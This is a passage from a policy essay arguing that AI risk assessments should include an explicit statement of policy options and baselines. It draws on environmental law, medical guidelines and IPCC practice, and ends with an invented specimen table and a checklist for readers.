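Another worry was that more options would mean more work and longer delays. The council expected the extra work to be fairly small, because assessors who have built a model to evaluate one option can reuse it for the others. I doubt this holds for AI. The effect of testing rules depends on how well tests detect dangerous abilities, while the effect of a treaty depends on what rival countries do, so a model of one would help little with the other.

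The council described its worked examples as stylised, so they explain the method but are not evidence that it improves decisions. There is better evidence of what goes wrong when the list of options is too short. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) describes how analysts in the 1970s compared coal with nuclear power for meeting America's electricity needs, but did not consider slowing the growth in demand. It also describes the billions of dollars spent assessing the risks of burying nuclear waste permanently at Yucca Mountain. Many people thought it would have been more useful to assess temporary storage while the debate about a permanent solution continued.

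A dispute in California shows how a factual assumption can rule out an option. In the early 1990s, the state sprayed the insecticide malathion to protect its fruit and vegetable industry from the Mediterranean fruit fly, and people argued about whether the spraying endangered residents' health. The state assumed that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit and that spraying would wipe them out. Critics believed that the flies were already established, in which case spraying could not eradicate them and biological control deserved consideration. If the critics were right, most of the research on malathion's danger was helping officials decide whether to use a method that would not work.

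The choice of what to measure can hide options too. When a company wanted to build a soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, the state planned to estimate how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. The city already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several contaminated sites, and its representatives wanted to know the total risk. EPA's regional office agreed to study that instead. AI companies could show that each new model adds only a little risk, and a government that assessed the models one at a time might never consider a limit on all of them together.

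### The legal duty to compare alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires a US federal agency to publish a statement of environmental effects before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Since Congress amended the act in 2023, the statement has had to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. If one alternative is to take no action, the agency must analyse any environmental harm that would result from not going ahead with the proposal.

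In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued more detailed regulations, which called the comparison of alternatives the heart of the statement. It withdrew them in 2025, so the duty to compare alternatives now comes from the act and each agency's procedures. In May of that year the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference when reviewing these statements. Agencies must still compare alternatives, but they now have more freedom to choose which ones.

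The agency draws up the list of options, often starting from someone else's plan. Burlington Air Express, a cargo company, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio, and the Federal Aviation Administration had to decide whether to approve the expansion of Toledo's airport. The agency examined two options in depth, approving the expansion and not approving it. Opponents sued, arguing that the agency should also have analysed keeping the hub in Fort Wayne. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency on this point, because the agency's goal was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo and keeping the hub in Fort Wayne would not do that.

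Whoever defines the purpose can therefore shorten the list of options. In Illinois, the Army Corps of Engineers assessed a plan to dam a creek and supply water to the city of Marion and a neighbouring water district. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never studied whether two separate sources would be better. In 1997 another appeals court held that this broke the law.

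A legislature could do the same thing with AI. If it defines a bill's purpose as keeping American companies ahead while managing the risks, a moratorium won't qualify as an alternative. If it defines the purpose as preventing superintelligence until somebody can prove it safe, testing rules won't qualify. In both cases, the disagreement between the 5% expert and the 50% expert would seem moot, because the definition would have removed one of the options they disagree about.

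The "no action" option needs a description in environmental assessments, as it does for AI. When an agency refuses to approve a new cargo hub, the cargo still has to go somewhere, and people near another airport may hear the planes instead.

An agency may also have to discuss options it has no power to carry out. In 1972 an appeals court reviewed the Interior Department's plan to lease areas off Louisiana for oil and gas drilling. The department could not lift the country's limits on oil imports, but the court held that it should have discussed that option, because the President and Congress would also use its environmental statement. The court did not require the department to discuss remote possibilities that would become available only after long debate and changes in the law.

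This rule makes sense for a document with several readers. An assessment of AI risk may go to a regulator, a legislature and a president, and one that covered only the regulator's options would leave out the disagreements that matter to the other two. The court's exclusion of remote possibilities is harder to apply to AI, because it could rule out a treaty.

### Naming what a treatment is compared with

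Doctors usually need to know how a treatment compares with the alternative, which is often another treatment. Many organisations use a system called GRADE to rate medical evidence and write guidelines. According to *GRADE guidelines*, guideline writers must specify the setting, the patients, the intervention and the comparator, which is what the patients would receive instead. *Core GRADE 1* structures the clinical question as PICO (population, intervention, comparison and outcome).

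The writers must also specify every important outcome, whether or not any study has measured it. They rate each outcome's importance before they gather the evidence and again after they complete the summaries. This stops them from giving an outcome more weight just because researchers have good data on it. An AI assessment that listed only well-measured outcomes would include the cost of filling in reports but leave out human extinction and the diseases a delayed AI might have cured.

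Antibiotics for ear infections show why a guideline question should specify the setting. MAGICapp's *What is and how to make a PICO question*, a help page for guideline writers, explains that the trial results apply to high- and middle-income countries, where an ear infection very rarely spreads to the bone behind the ear. Where that happens more often, antibiotics may prevent much more harm.

A misleading comparison can make a treatment look better than it is. A 2000 BMJ review by the psychiatrist John Geddes and colleagues covered 52 trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with older ones. The newer drugs seemed more effective and easier to tolerate, but many of the trials had used high doses of the older drugs, and both advantages disappeared when the dose was moderate. The newer drugs still caused fewer movement problems, so their benefit was real but smaller than doctors had believed.

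The same mistake can change the answer in the AI example. An expert who puts the risk at 27% expects a loss of 270 with no new policy, 258 with the moratorium and 245 with testing rules. An assessment that compared the moratorium only with no new policy would make it look worthwhile to this expert, and to anyone else whose estimate was between 25% and 29.6%, even though testing rules have a lower expected loss. If a government already has testing rules, or could easily adopt them, they are the right comparison for a moratorium.

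Guideline panels usually end by recommending a treatment, so their work is only a partial model for an assessment that recommends nothing. But a panel that stopped before making a recommendation would need a comparator just as much.

### How governments put a climate target on the list

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for the world's governments, usually describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its principles require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so they may not recommend policies, but they may cover scientific, technical and economic facts that bear on particular ones. Governments approve the outline of each report before scientists write it, and approve its summary line by line at the end.

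Governments therefore strongly influence which options the scientists study. For years, climate diplomacy concentrated on keeping global warming below 2°C. Small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to rising seas, pressed for a limit of 1.5°C. In 2014, when the IPCC reviewed ways to cut emissions, it noted that few studies had explored how to meet the lower limit.

In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, and they invited the IPCC to report on the 1.5°C limit. Researchers then produced many new studies. The IPCC's report, published in October 2018, found that 70% to 90% of the world's remaining coral reefs would probably disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. It also found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45%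 from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, but it did not tell governments to make these cuts.

Lack of research on an option is a poor reason to leave it out of an assessment, because researchers may not study it until somebody asks. Similarly, companies looked harder for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals when controls seemed likely. Few people will carefully estimate the effects of an AI treaty if no government commissions the work.

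The report followed the rule of neutrality but still influenced how people judge climate policy, because governments' choice to compare 1.5°C and 2°C made those two levels the standard. A report comparing 2°C and 2.5°C could have followed the same rule and given its readers a different idea of what an ambitious policy was.

### When readers mistake a bad case for the baseline

Climate scientists use a scenario called RCP8.5 to study what very high emissions would do. It assumes that governments adopt no climate policies and that people burn far more coal. Its emissions are high even for a world without such policies, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as though it described where the world was heading.

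The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in Nature in 2020. They pointed out that the scenario required coal use to rise more than fivefold by the end of the century, and estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming instead of the scenario's nearly 5°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later that year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario's, and that the scenario was still useful for studying the period up to mid-century.

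They could both have a point, because people use scenarios for more than one purpose. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know about a bad case that will probably never happen. An analyst estimating how much harm a policy would prevent needs the most plausible account of what would happen without it, because a bad case would exaggerate the benefit.

The same confusion could reverse the advice in the AI example. Suppose an assessment gives a 50% risk for a world in which companies do no safety work, and readers mistake this for the baseline. They would conclude that the moratorium reduces the expected loss from 500 to 350. If the real baseline is 20%, because companies will do a good deal of safety work anyway, the moratorium increases the expected loss from 200 to 230. People who read only the headline could make this mistake even if the assessors labelled the 50% correctly, as the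 scientists who designed RCP8.5 did with their scenario.

### When a modelled option looks available

The IPCC's 2014 report also included hundreds of modelled pathways, each describing how energy use and emissions might change over the century. Most of those that kept warming below 2°C relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The usual method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the carbon underground, which nobody had done at close to the necessary scale.

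The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony criticised these pathways in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) and in a longer article the following year. They argued that the pathways had made it easier for policymakers to treat a speculative technology as a normal part of climate policy before much public debate about whether it was workable or desirable. In their view, a pathway can influence the future as well as describe it, so scientists who publish one share some responsibility for what people do with it.

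The models selected carbon removal because they calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and give distant costs less weight than immediate ones. Removing carbon after 2050 can therefore look cheaper than cutting emissions now. Modellers can correctly reply that their results only describe what would follow if the technology worked, but a reader who sees it in nearly every pathway may forget that condition.

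The IPCC's 2018 report handled this better by highlighting four pathways that relied on carbon removal to very different degrees. One used much less energy and removed carbon only through tree planting and similar changes in land use. This showed readers what governments would have to do if the more speculative methods failed.

Some AI policy options also work well in a model, such as the slowdown that ended the experts' dispute in the earlier example, which used invented figures. If an assessment assumed in every scenario that future AI systems would solve the safety problem, or that inspectors could reliably detect secret training, readers might start to treat these hopes as settled. Including at least one scenario without these assumptions would show how much the result depends on them.

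### Mapping several routes

In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) propose a way for assessors to discuss policies without choosing one. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC working group on cutting emissions. He and Kowarsch acknowledge that the group already used the approach to some extent, so the article is partly a defence of work he had led.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch begin by rejecting two common views of what experts should do. In the view they call technocratic, experts recommend the best policy. In the "decisionist" view, politicians choose the goals and experts neutrally identify the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think experts can do neither without making value judgements, because even words such as "risk" and "efficiency" contain them. An expert who believes their work is value-free may end up promoting one side's values without noticing.

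They also argue that people cannot judge a goal separately from the means of reaching it. This idea comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who judged proposals by their practical consequences. In their hypothetical case, governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and choose carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Farmers then grow fuel crops on a large scale. These crops replace some fossil fuel and make the air cleaner, but farmers may clear land for them, which releases greenhouse gases, and food may become more expensive.

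Governments that had not thought about food now have to add it to their goals. They may look for another way to cut emissions, or conclude that the 2°C target itself needs to change. Assessors can trace these consequences and describe several routes, in consultation with the people affected. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a short account from PIK, the climate research institute in Potsdam, gives energy security and the fight against poverty as other goals to check each route against. Weighing the goals against one another remains a job for democratic politics.

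For AI, this would mean describing testing rules, a slowdown and a long pause as separate options, and working through each in enough detail to see its side effects. A long pause might require governments to monitor researchers as well as chips. Someone who supported the pause to prevent a catastrophe might then add scientific freedom to the list of goals and look for a version of the pause that protected more of it.

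Beck and Mahony are sceptical of the comparison with mapmaking, because people who draw maps also decide what to leave out. Adding pathways only partly solves this, since five that all depend on the same unproven technology give a government less real choice than two that don't. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve outsiders from the start, partly because researchers are unlikely to think of every goal and option themselves, but they accept that the whole exercise would be hard work.

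### What transfers to AI

All four fields make people state what an option is being compared with, though they use different terms for it. A regulator's "no intervention", a doctor's comparator and a climate scientist's baseline scenario serve similar purposes. The fields also make an identifiable person or body responsible for listing the options, so critics know whom to contact when the list is too short.

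The slow pace of these assessments would be a serious problem for AI. The IPCC publishes its main assessments roughly every seven years, and its report on 1.5°C took almost three years from invitation to publication. In the 2010s, federal agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete a full environmental statement, and the 2023 amendments now generally give them two years. The proposals for a ten-year hardware pause, limits on superintelligence and a compulsory wait after training came less than six months after Amodei's call for the power to block unsafe models. An assessment that fixed its list of options in June 2026 and appeared a year later would have missed most of those that governments were arguing about.

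AI companies also know more than anyone else about what is technically possible, and some of the main proposals come from them. They are in much the same position as the cargo company that wanted a hub in Toledo. A company's proposal can be a good place to start, but assessors who let it define the purpose may never examine options the company would dislike.

The evidence about what each option would do is much weaker for AI than for these other fields. Doctors have trials, aviation regulators can measure noise at existing airports, and climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures. Nobody has observed the effects of a moratorium on frontier AI, and a guideline panel would probably give the available estimates of its effects GRADE's lowest rating, "very low" certainty.

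Even weak evidence can be enough for some people to choose between the options. In the example, the expert who puts the risk at 5% rejects the moratorium however well it would work. An expert who put the risk at 80% would choose it over testing rules even if it removed only 30% of the risk.

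## Writing the statement of options in an AI risk assessment

Two groups of scientists now assess AI risk for governments around the world. Both describe dozens of measures without recommending policies. But neither sets out the options a government has in a particular decision and which scientific disagreements would change its choice. A short statement of options could do this, and their reports already contain much of the material for one.

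### What the International AI Safety Report covers

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for that purpose and "does not make specific policy recommendations".

The options listed include 37 methods for finding, analysing, reducing and governing risk, from paying people who report flaws to protecting whistleblowers. They also include 17 technical safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from training data. AI companies carry out most of these. Government measures include the EU's AI Act and a Californian law that requires companies to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

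Pauses appear as companies' promises about their own models. OpenAI promises to halt development of any model that reaches the company's "critical" level of danger until the safeguards meet a matching standard, and Meta promises to stop development at its own highest level. The closest entry to a government ban is "red lines or prohibitions", which covers limits on what AI can do, what harm it causes or how people use it. The authors note that such limits are hard to agree on and enforce.

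They discuss international coordination in general terms, without naming a treaty. Coordination could stop companies from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules, but it takes long negotiations and leaves each country less free to decide for itself.

The report includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They range from progress stalling, with AI still needing a lot of human help, to AI matching or surpassing people at cognitive work. The scenarios differ in technical obstacles, investment and breakthroughs, but none specifies which safety laws are in force, so they don't provide a policy baseline.

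Bengio and colleagues connect one disagreement to policy. Experts disagree about how fast organisations will adopt AI. Programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years, while AI that diagnoses patients accurately in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Policies designed for rapid adoption may be premature if organisations adopt AI slowly, and policies that assume a delay may be too weak if adoption is fast.

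This is close to what a legislature needs, but it lacks a specific policy and a date. A legislature might be able to delay a rule on diagnostic software even when it could not delay one on coding agents.

### What the United Nations panel covers

The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Their first findings are in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The panel is meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and it may not assess military uses of AI.

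The panel discusses independent testing of the most capable models, reports of serious incidents, checks on how AI affects human rights, and rules on who is liable when an AI agent does damage. It also covers public investment in computing power and skills, a mix of binding laws and voluntary codes, and a permanent UN forum where governments, scientists and AI companies could talk. These measures do not include a moratorium on frontier AI or a treaty to limit it, and the panel does not state which policies it assumes when it describes future risks.

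The panel does weigh one ban. Some governments are considering restrictions on children's use of AI, and the panel observes that barring minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would do nothing for adults. Scientists who may not prescribe policy can therefore still describe the drawbacks of a specific prohibition, and they could describe the effects of a moratorium in the same way.

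The panel reports disagreements about the economy in detail. Conservative forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. In a large survey, economists and other experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and only a little about how fast AI will advance. Researchers can use this to decide what to study, but a finance minister would still have to work out which tax or training programme should change depending on who is right.

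The sentence "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them" comes close to an assumption about the option set. Anyone who accepts it has little reason to list a treaty that nobody has signed. The panel also finds little evidence about whether existing instruments work. Both statements can be true, because governments can adopt an instrument before anyone has tested it. But someone who puts the risk at 50% might want to know what the instruments are needed for before agreeing that most of them exist.

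Timing explains only part of what is missing. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the United Nations panel reported before researchers proposed the ten-year hardware pause and before OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence. But campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023.

### Naming the decision

Assessors should start a statement of options by naming the decision-maker, the decision and its due date. The date matters because a study that takes a year cannot inform a vote in three months.

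An assessment for the whole world needs more than one list of options because governments differ in what they can do. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. American and Chinese leaders could halt most frontier training by acting at home. A few other governments could restrict the supply of chips or of the machines that make them. Most of the rest can decide how their own citizens test and use AI, and whether to join an agreement.

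In a country with no frontier developers, the experts' dispute has no effect on whether to impose a moratorium, as in the earlier case of a state acting alone. It could still affect whether the country should sign a treaty. Assessors could therefore write a separate short list of options for each kind of government.

### Describing the baseline

Bengio and colleagues have already collected much of the information needed for a baseline. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. By December, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and 17 Chinese companies had made safety pledges through an industry alliance.

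To turn this record into a baseline, assessors must say which of these practices they expect to last. Bengio and colleagues cite a study finding that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, so a baseline that assumed full compliance would probably understate the risk.

The baseline should hold policies fixed but let the technology vary. An expert might see a 10% chance that AI progress accelerates, and put the risk of catastrophe at 41% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is then 5% (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), so in the running example she prefers testing rules. But if she knew that progress was accelerating, she would prefer the moratorium, because 41% is above the switching point of 29.6%.

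If assessors published only the 5%, nobody would see this. Separate estimates for the two cases would give a government a reason to add a plan to wait and then act.

### Choosing and defining the options

Assessors should set the rule for including options before calculating results, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing options to suit an answer. They might include every measure that a government or legislator has formally proposed by a certain date, and any other measure that at least one side in a major disagreement would consider worth trying.

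Each option then needs a definition. "Red lines or prohibitions" would be too vague, because it could mean a ban on using AI for one purpose or a ban on building superintelligence. The companies' promises are more specific, and a legislature could adapt them. For example, a law could require every developer to halt work on any model that reaches a defined level of danger until its safeguards are adequate, as OpenAI has promised to do. Assessors could estimate the effects of this conditional pause separately from those of an immediate moratorium.

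The statement should also list the policies the assessors left out and give the reasons. Bengio and colleagues already do this for risks. Their 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. They explain that they narrowed the new edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. A few similar sentences would be enough to cover the omitted policies.

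Readers of an assessment may need to know why it omits an option. Rival states negotiating a treaty on frontier AI could hardly avoid military questions, so the UN panel's mandate might require it to leave out parts of such a treaty. The panel should say if this is the reason, because readers might otherwise assume that its 40 scientists had considered the treaty and thought it unworkable.

### Whether listing an option endorses it

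A government that opposes a moratorium may object to seeing one in an official table, because people often treat a list of measures as a list of recommendations. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention stronger infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better-prepared institutions as ways to make society more resilient. But *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news summary from the sustainable-development institute IISD, presents these as measures that their report "calls for".

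Governments and officials do something similar. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026*, says that the report makes no specific recommendations, then concludes from it that there is a "further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management. In a press release for the UN panel's report, the United Nations (2026) quoted Secretary-General António Guterres urging all leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay".

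These readers found support for action in reports that did not include a moratorium among the options for governments to consider. An assessment can therefore influence policy without including a moratorium, but leaving it out hides the dispute between the 5% expert and the 50% expert.

Assessors can reduce the appearance of endorsement by describing every option under the same headings, including its costs, and by giving "no new policy" its own entry. They can also state that listing a policy does not imply endorsing it, just as Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in their report does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires action.

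A table of options and their costs may even be more neutral than ordinary prose. For example, the UN panel describes a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it as the "most urgent governance shift required". Many readers would take that for a recommendation, and the panel gives no alternative or cost alongside it.

### Who draws up the list

The scientists controlled the content of both reports. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over theirs and received technical feedback from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN panel also decided what to include in its report.

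Governments might take more notice of options they had requested, as they did when they asked climate scientists about 1.5°C of warming. But they might also bargain over the list. A country with leading AI companies could refuse to let the list include a moratorium, and its rivals could demand something in return. The negotiators might settle on a phrase like "appropriate measures", which everyone could accept because it commits nobody to anything, but no expert could estimate the risk under an option that vague.

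One remedy is to use two lists of options. Governments would commission the first, and the assessors would add a wider list of their own, clearly marked. Governments could propose additions to the wider list but could not remove anything from it. The assessors could then test each disagreement against both lists.

Member states could ask the UN panel for a brief on the effects of four or five named policies. The panel is ready to take on tasks that member states set, and it plans short briefs between its annual reports, possibly including one on how well governance instruments work.

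The authors' own list of options also needs checking, because scientists have opinions about policy too. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Such overlap is hard to avoid when governments want leading experts, but it makes an option's absence from both reports weaker evidence against that option than if the two groups were fully separate. If the authors published a reply to every outside suggestion, as the National Research Council proposed for chemicals, critics could see why an option was missing.

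### Keeping the list readable

Many of the 37 methods that Bengio and colleagues describe are not options for a government. A fishbone diagram, for example, is a way to draw the causes of an accident. If a government could adopt or reject each of the 37 methods, it would have about 137 billion possible packages.

The main table should therefore contain perhaps three to six options, with the rest in an annex. An option belongs in the main table if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one credible risk estimate, or if the decision-maker is seriously considering it. In the running example, the moratorium could move to the annex once the cheaper slowdown is available, with a note that it would return to the main table if the slowdown proved unworkable.

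To apply this rule, the assessors have to decide whose estimates are credible. The total ban, for example, costs 300 and removes the whole risk, but it is better than the slowdown only if the risk is above 70% (280 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4)). If the assessors treat Yampolskiy's 99% as credible, the ban belongs in the main table. If they consider only estimates up to 50%, it goes in the annex unless the government is already considering it. They should state the range they used so that a reader who finds it too narrow knows which options to look up.

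### Estimating the risk under each option

For many measures, the accurate entry is "no estimate". The UN panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that governments and companies rarely measure the instruments' real-world effects. Bengio and colleagues also report that evidence on how well current practices reduce risk is limited.

A rough range can still be useful. Suppose assessors can say only that the moratorium in the running example would remove 45% to 75% of the risk. At either end of that range, the 50% expert prefers the moratorium to testing rules and the 5% expert rejects it, so a more precise figure would not change either expert's choice.

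Assessors can also show how much evidence supports an estimate. Lohn suggests dividing 100% into three parts: confidence that a catastrophe will happen, confidence that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 5% might come from a split of 5%, 95% and 0%, or from one of 1%, 19% and 80%, because in both the evidence is 19 to 1 against a catastrophe.

With the first division, the evidence allows at most 5% confidence in a catastrophe. With the second, confidence could reach 81% if everything now unknown turned out to point toward one. Lohn warns that such figures do not always work as upper and lower limits on a probability, especially when assessors combine the judgments of experts who contradict one another. Reporting each expert's division separately would be safer.

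### Identifying the disagreements that matter

To say which disagreements change the choice of policy, assessors have to compare the harm of a catastrophe with the cost of each option. This comparison involves a value judgement that many scientists would prefer to leave to politicians.

Assessors can leave most of the judgment to politicians by reporting the values for which their result holds. In the running example, the 5% expert and the 50% expert choose different options from the original three whenever the loss from a catastrophe is between 592 and 5,920. Politicians can then decide whether their own view falls in that range. The assessors also have to name the decision rule they used.

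This part of the statement should also cover disagreements about how well each policy would work.

### A specimen

The assessment below is invented, and so are all its figures, which come from the running example. The costs are in the example's units.

| Part of the statement | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Decision and date | Parliament votes on an AI safety bill in June 2027. We compiled this list on 15 January 2027. |
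| Baseline | Parliament passes no new AI law. Companies continue their present voluntary tests. Other countries keep their current rules. |
| Options covered | Testing rules: developers must test new frontier models and publish the results. Moratorium: developers here and in partner countries must stop training new frontier models for three years. |
| Options left out | A limit on growth in computing power, because nobody has drafted one. |
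| Who chose the options | The science ministry chose testing rules. We added the moratorium. |
| Assumptions | Testing rules cost 2, the moratorium 150 and a catastrophe 1,000. We compare expected losses. |
| Risk of an AI catastrophe (a million deaths or more) by 2040 | Expert A: 5% under the baseline, 4.5% with testing rules, 2% with the moratorium. Expert B: 50%, 45% and 20%. |
| Disagreements that change the choice | In the ministry's set, none: both experts' figures favour testing rules. With the moratorium added, Expert B's figures favour the moratorium. The choice changes at a baseline risk of 29.6%. If a computing limit cost 20 and worked as well as the moratorium, both experts' figures would favour it. |

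Members of parliament must still decide for themselves how to vote after reading the specimen. A member who thought a catastrophe would be only half as bad, with a loss of 500, could redo the calculation. The switching point would rise to 59.2%, and testing rules would be the better option even on Expert B's figures. Another member might set aside the experts' dispute and ask the ministry to draft a computing limit.

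The table is brief because it gives only one figure per expert for each option. It leaves out the reasons for the figures and the uncertainty about the moratorium's effect. The rest of the assessment would have to supply both, with a reference from each row to the pages that support it.

### Keeping the statement up to date

A list of options and the evidence behind it can go out of date within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident followed in July. It fell short of that scenario, but a government making a decision in August would have wanted to know whether it had changed the researchers' view.

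Assessors don't need to repeat the whole assessment each time a new option appears. To add the slowdown to the specimen, they would need only its cost and the share of the risk it removes, because the experts' baseline estimates would stay the same. They could publish a new dated version every three months, or whenever a government or legislator formally proposed a new kind of measure, and keep the old versions online so readers could see what changed.

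The UN panel plans to update its findings during the year, and its first full report is due in 2027. Each update could reopen the bargaining among governments, so it may be better to fix the commissioned list of options for a year and let the authors revise only the wider set.

### A checklist for readers

Many assessments will not include a statement of options. A reader can often reconstruct one by looking for the answers to these questions in the text, and can send the authors any questions it doesn't answer.

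- Whose decision is this for, and when is it due?
- What do the authors assume that governments and companies will do if nobody adopts a new policy?
- Could two people read the description of an option and imagine different policies?
- Which serious proposals are missing, and do the authors explain why?
- Who chose the options, and could a government or company have removed one?
- Do the authors estimate the risk under each option, or give a single figure that includes a guess about future policy?
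- Which option would each side choose in the disagreements that the authors emphasise?
- Would those choices change if the list included a stronger option, or a cheaper one that worked as well?
- When did the authors last update the list, and what have governments proposed since?
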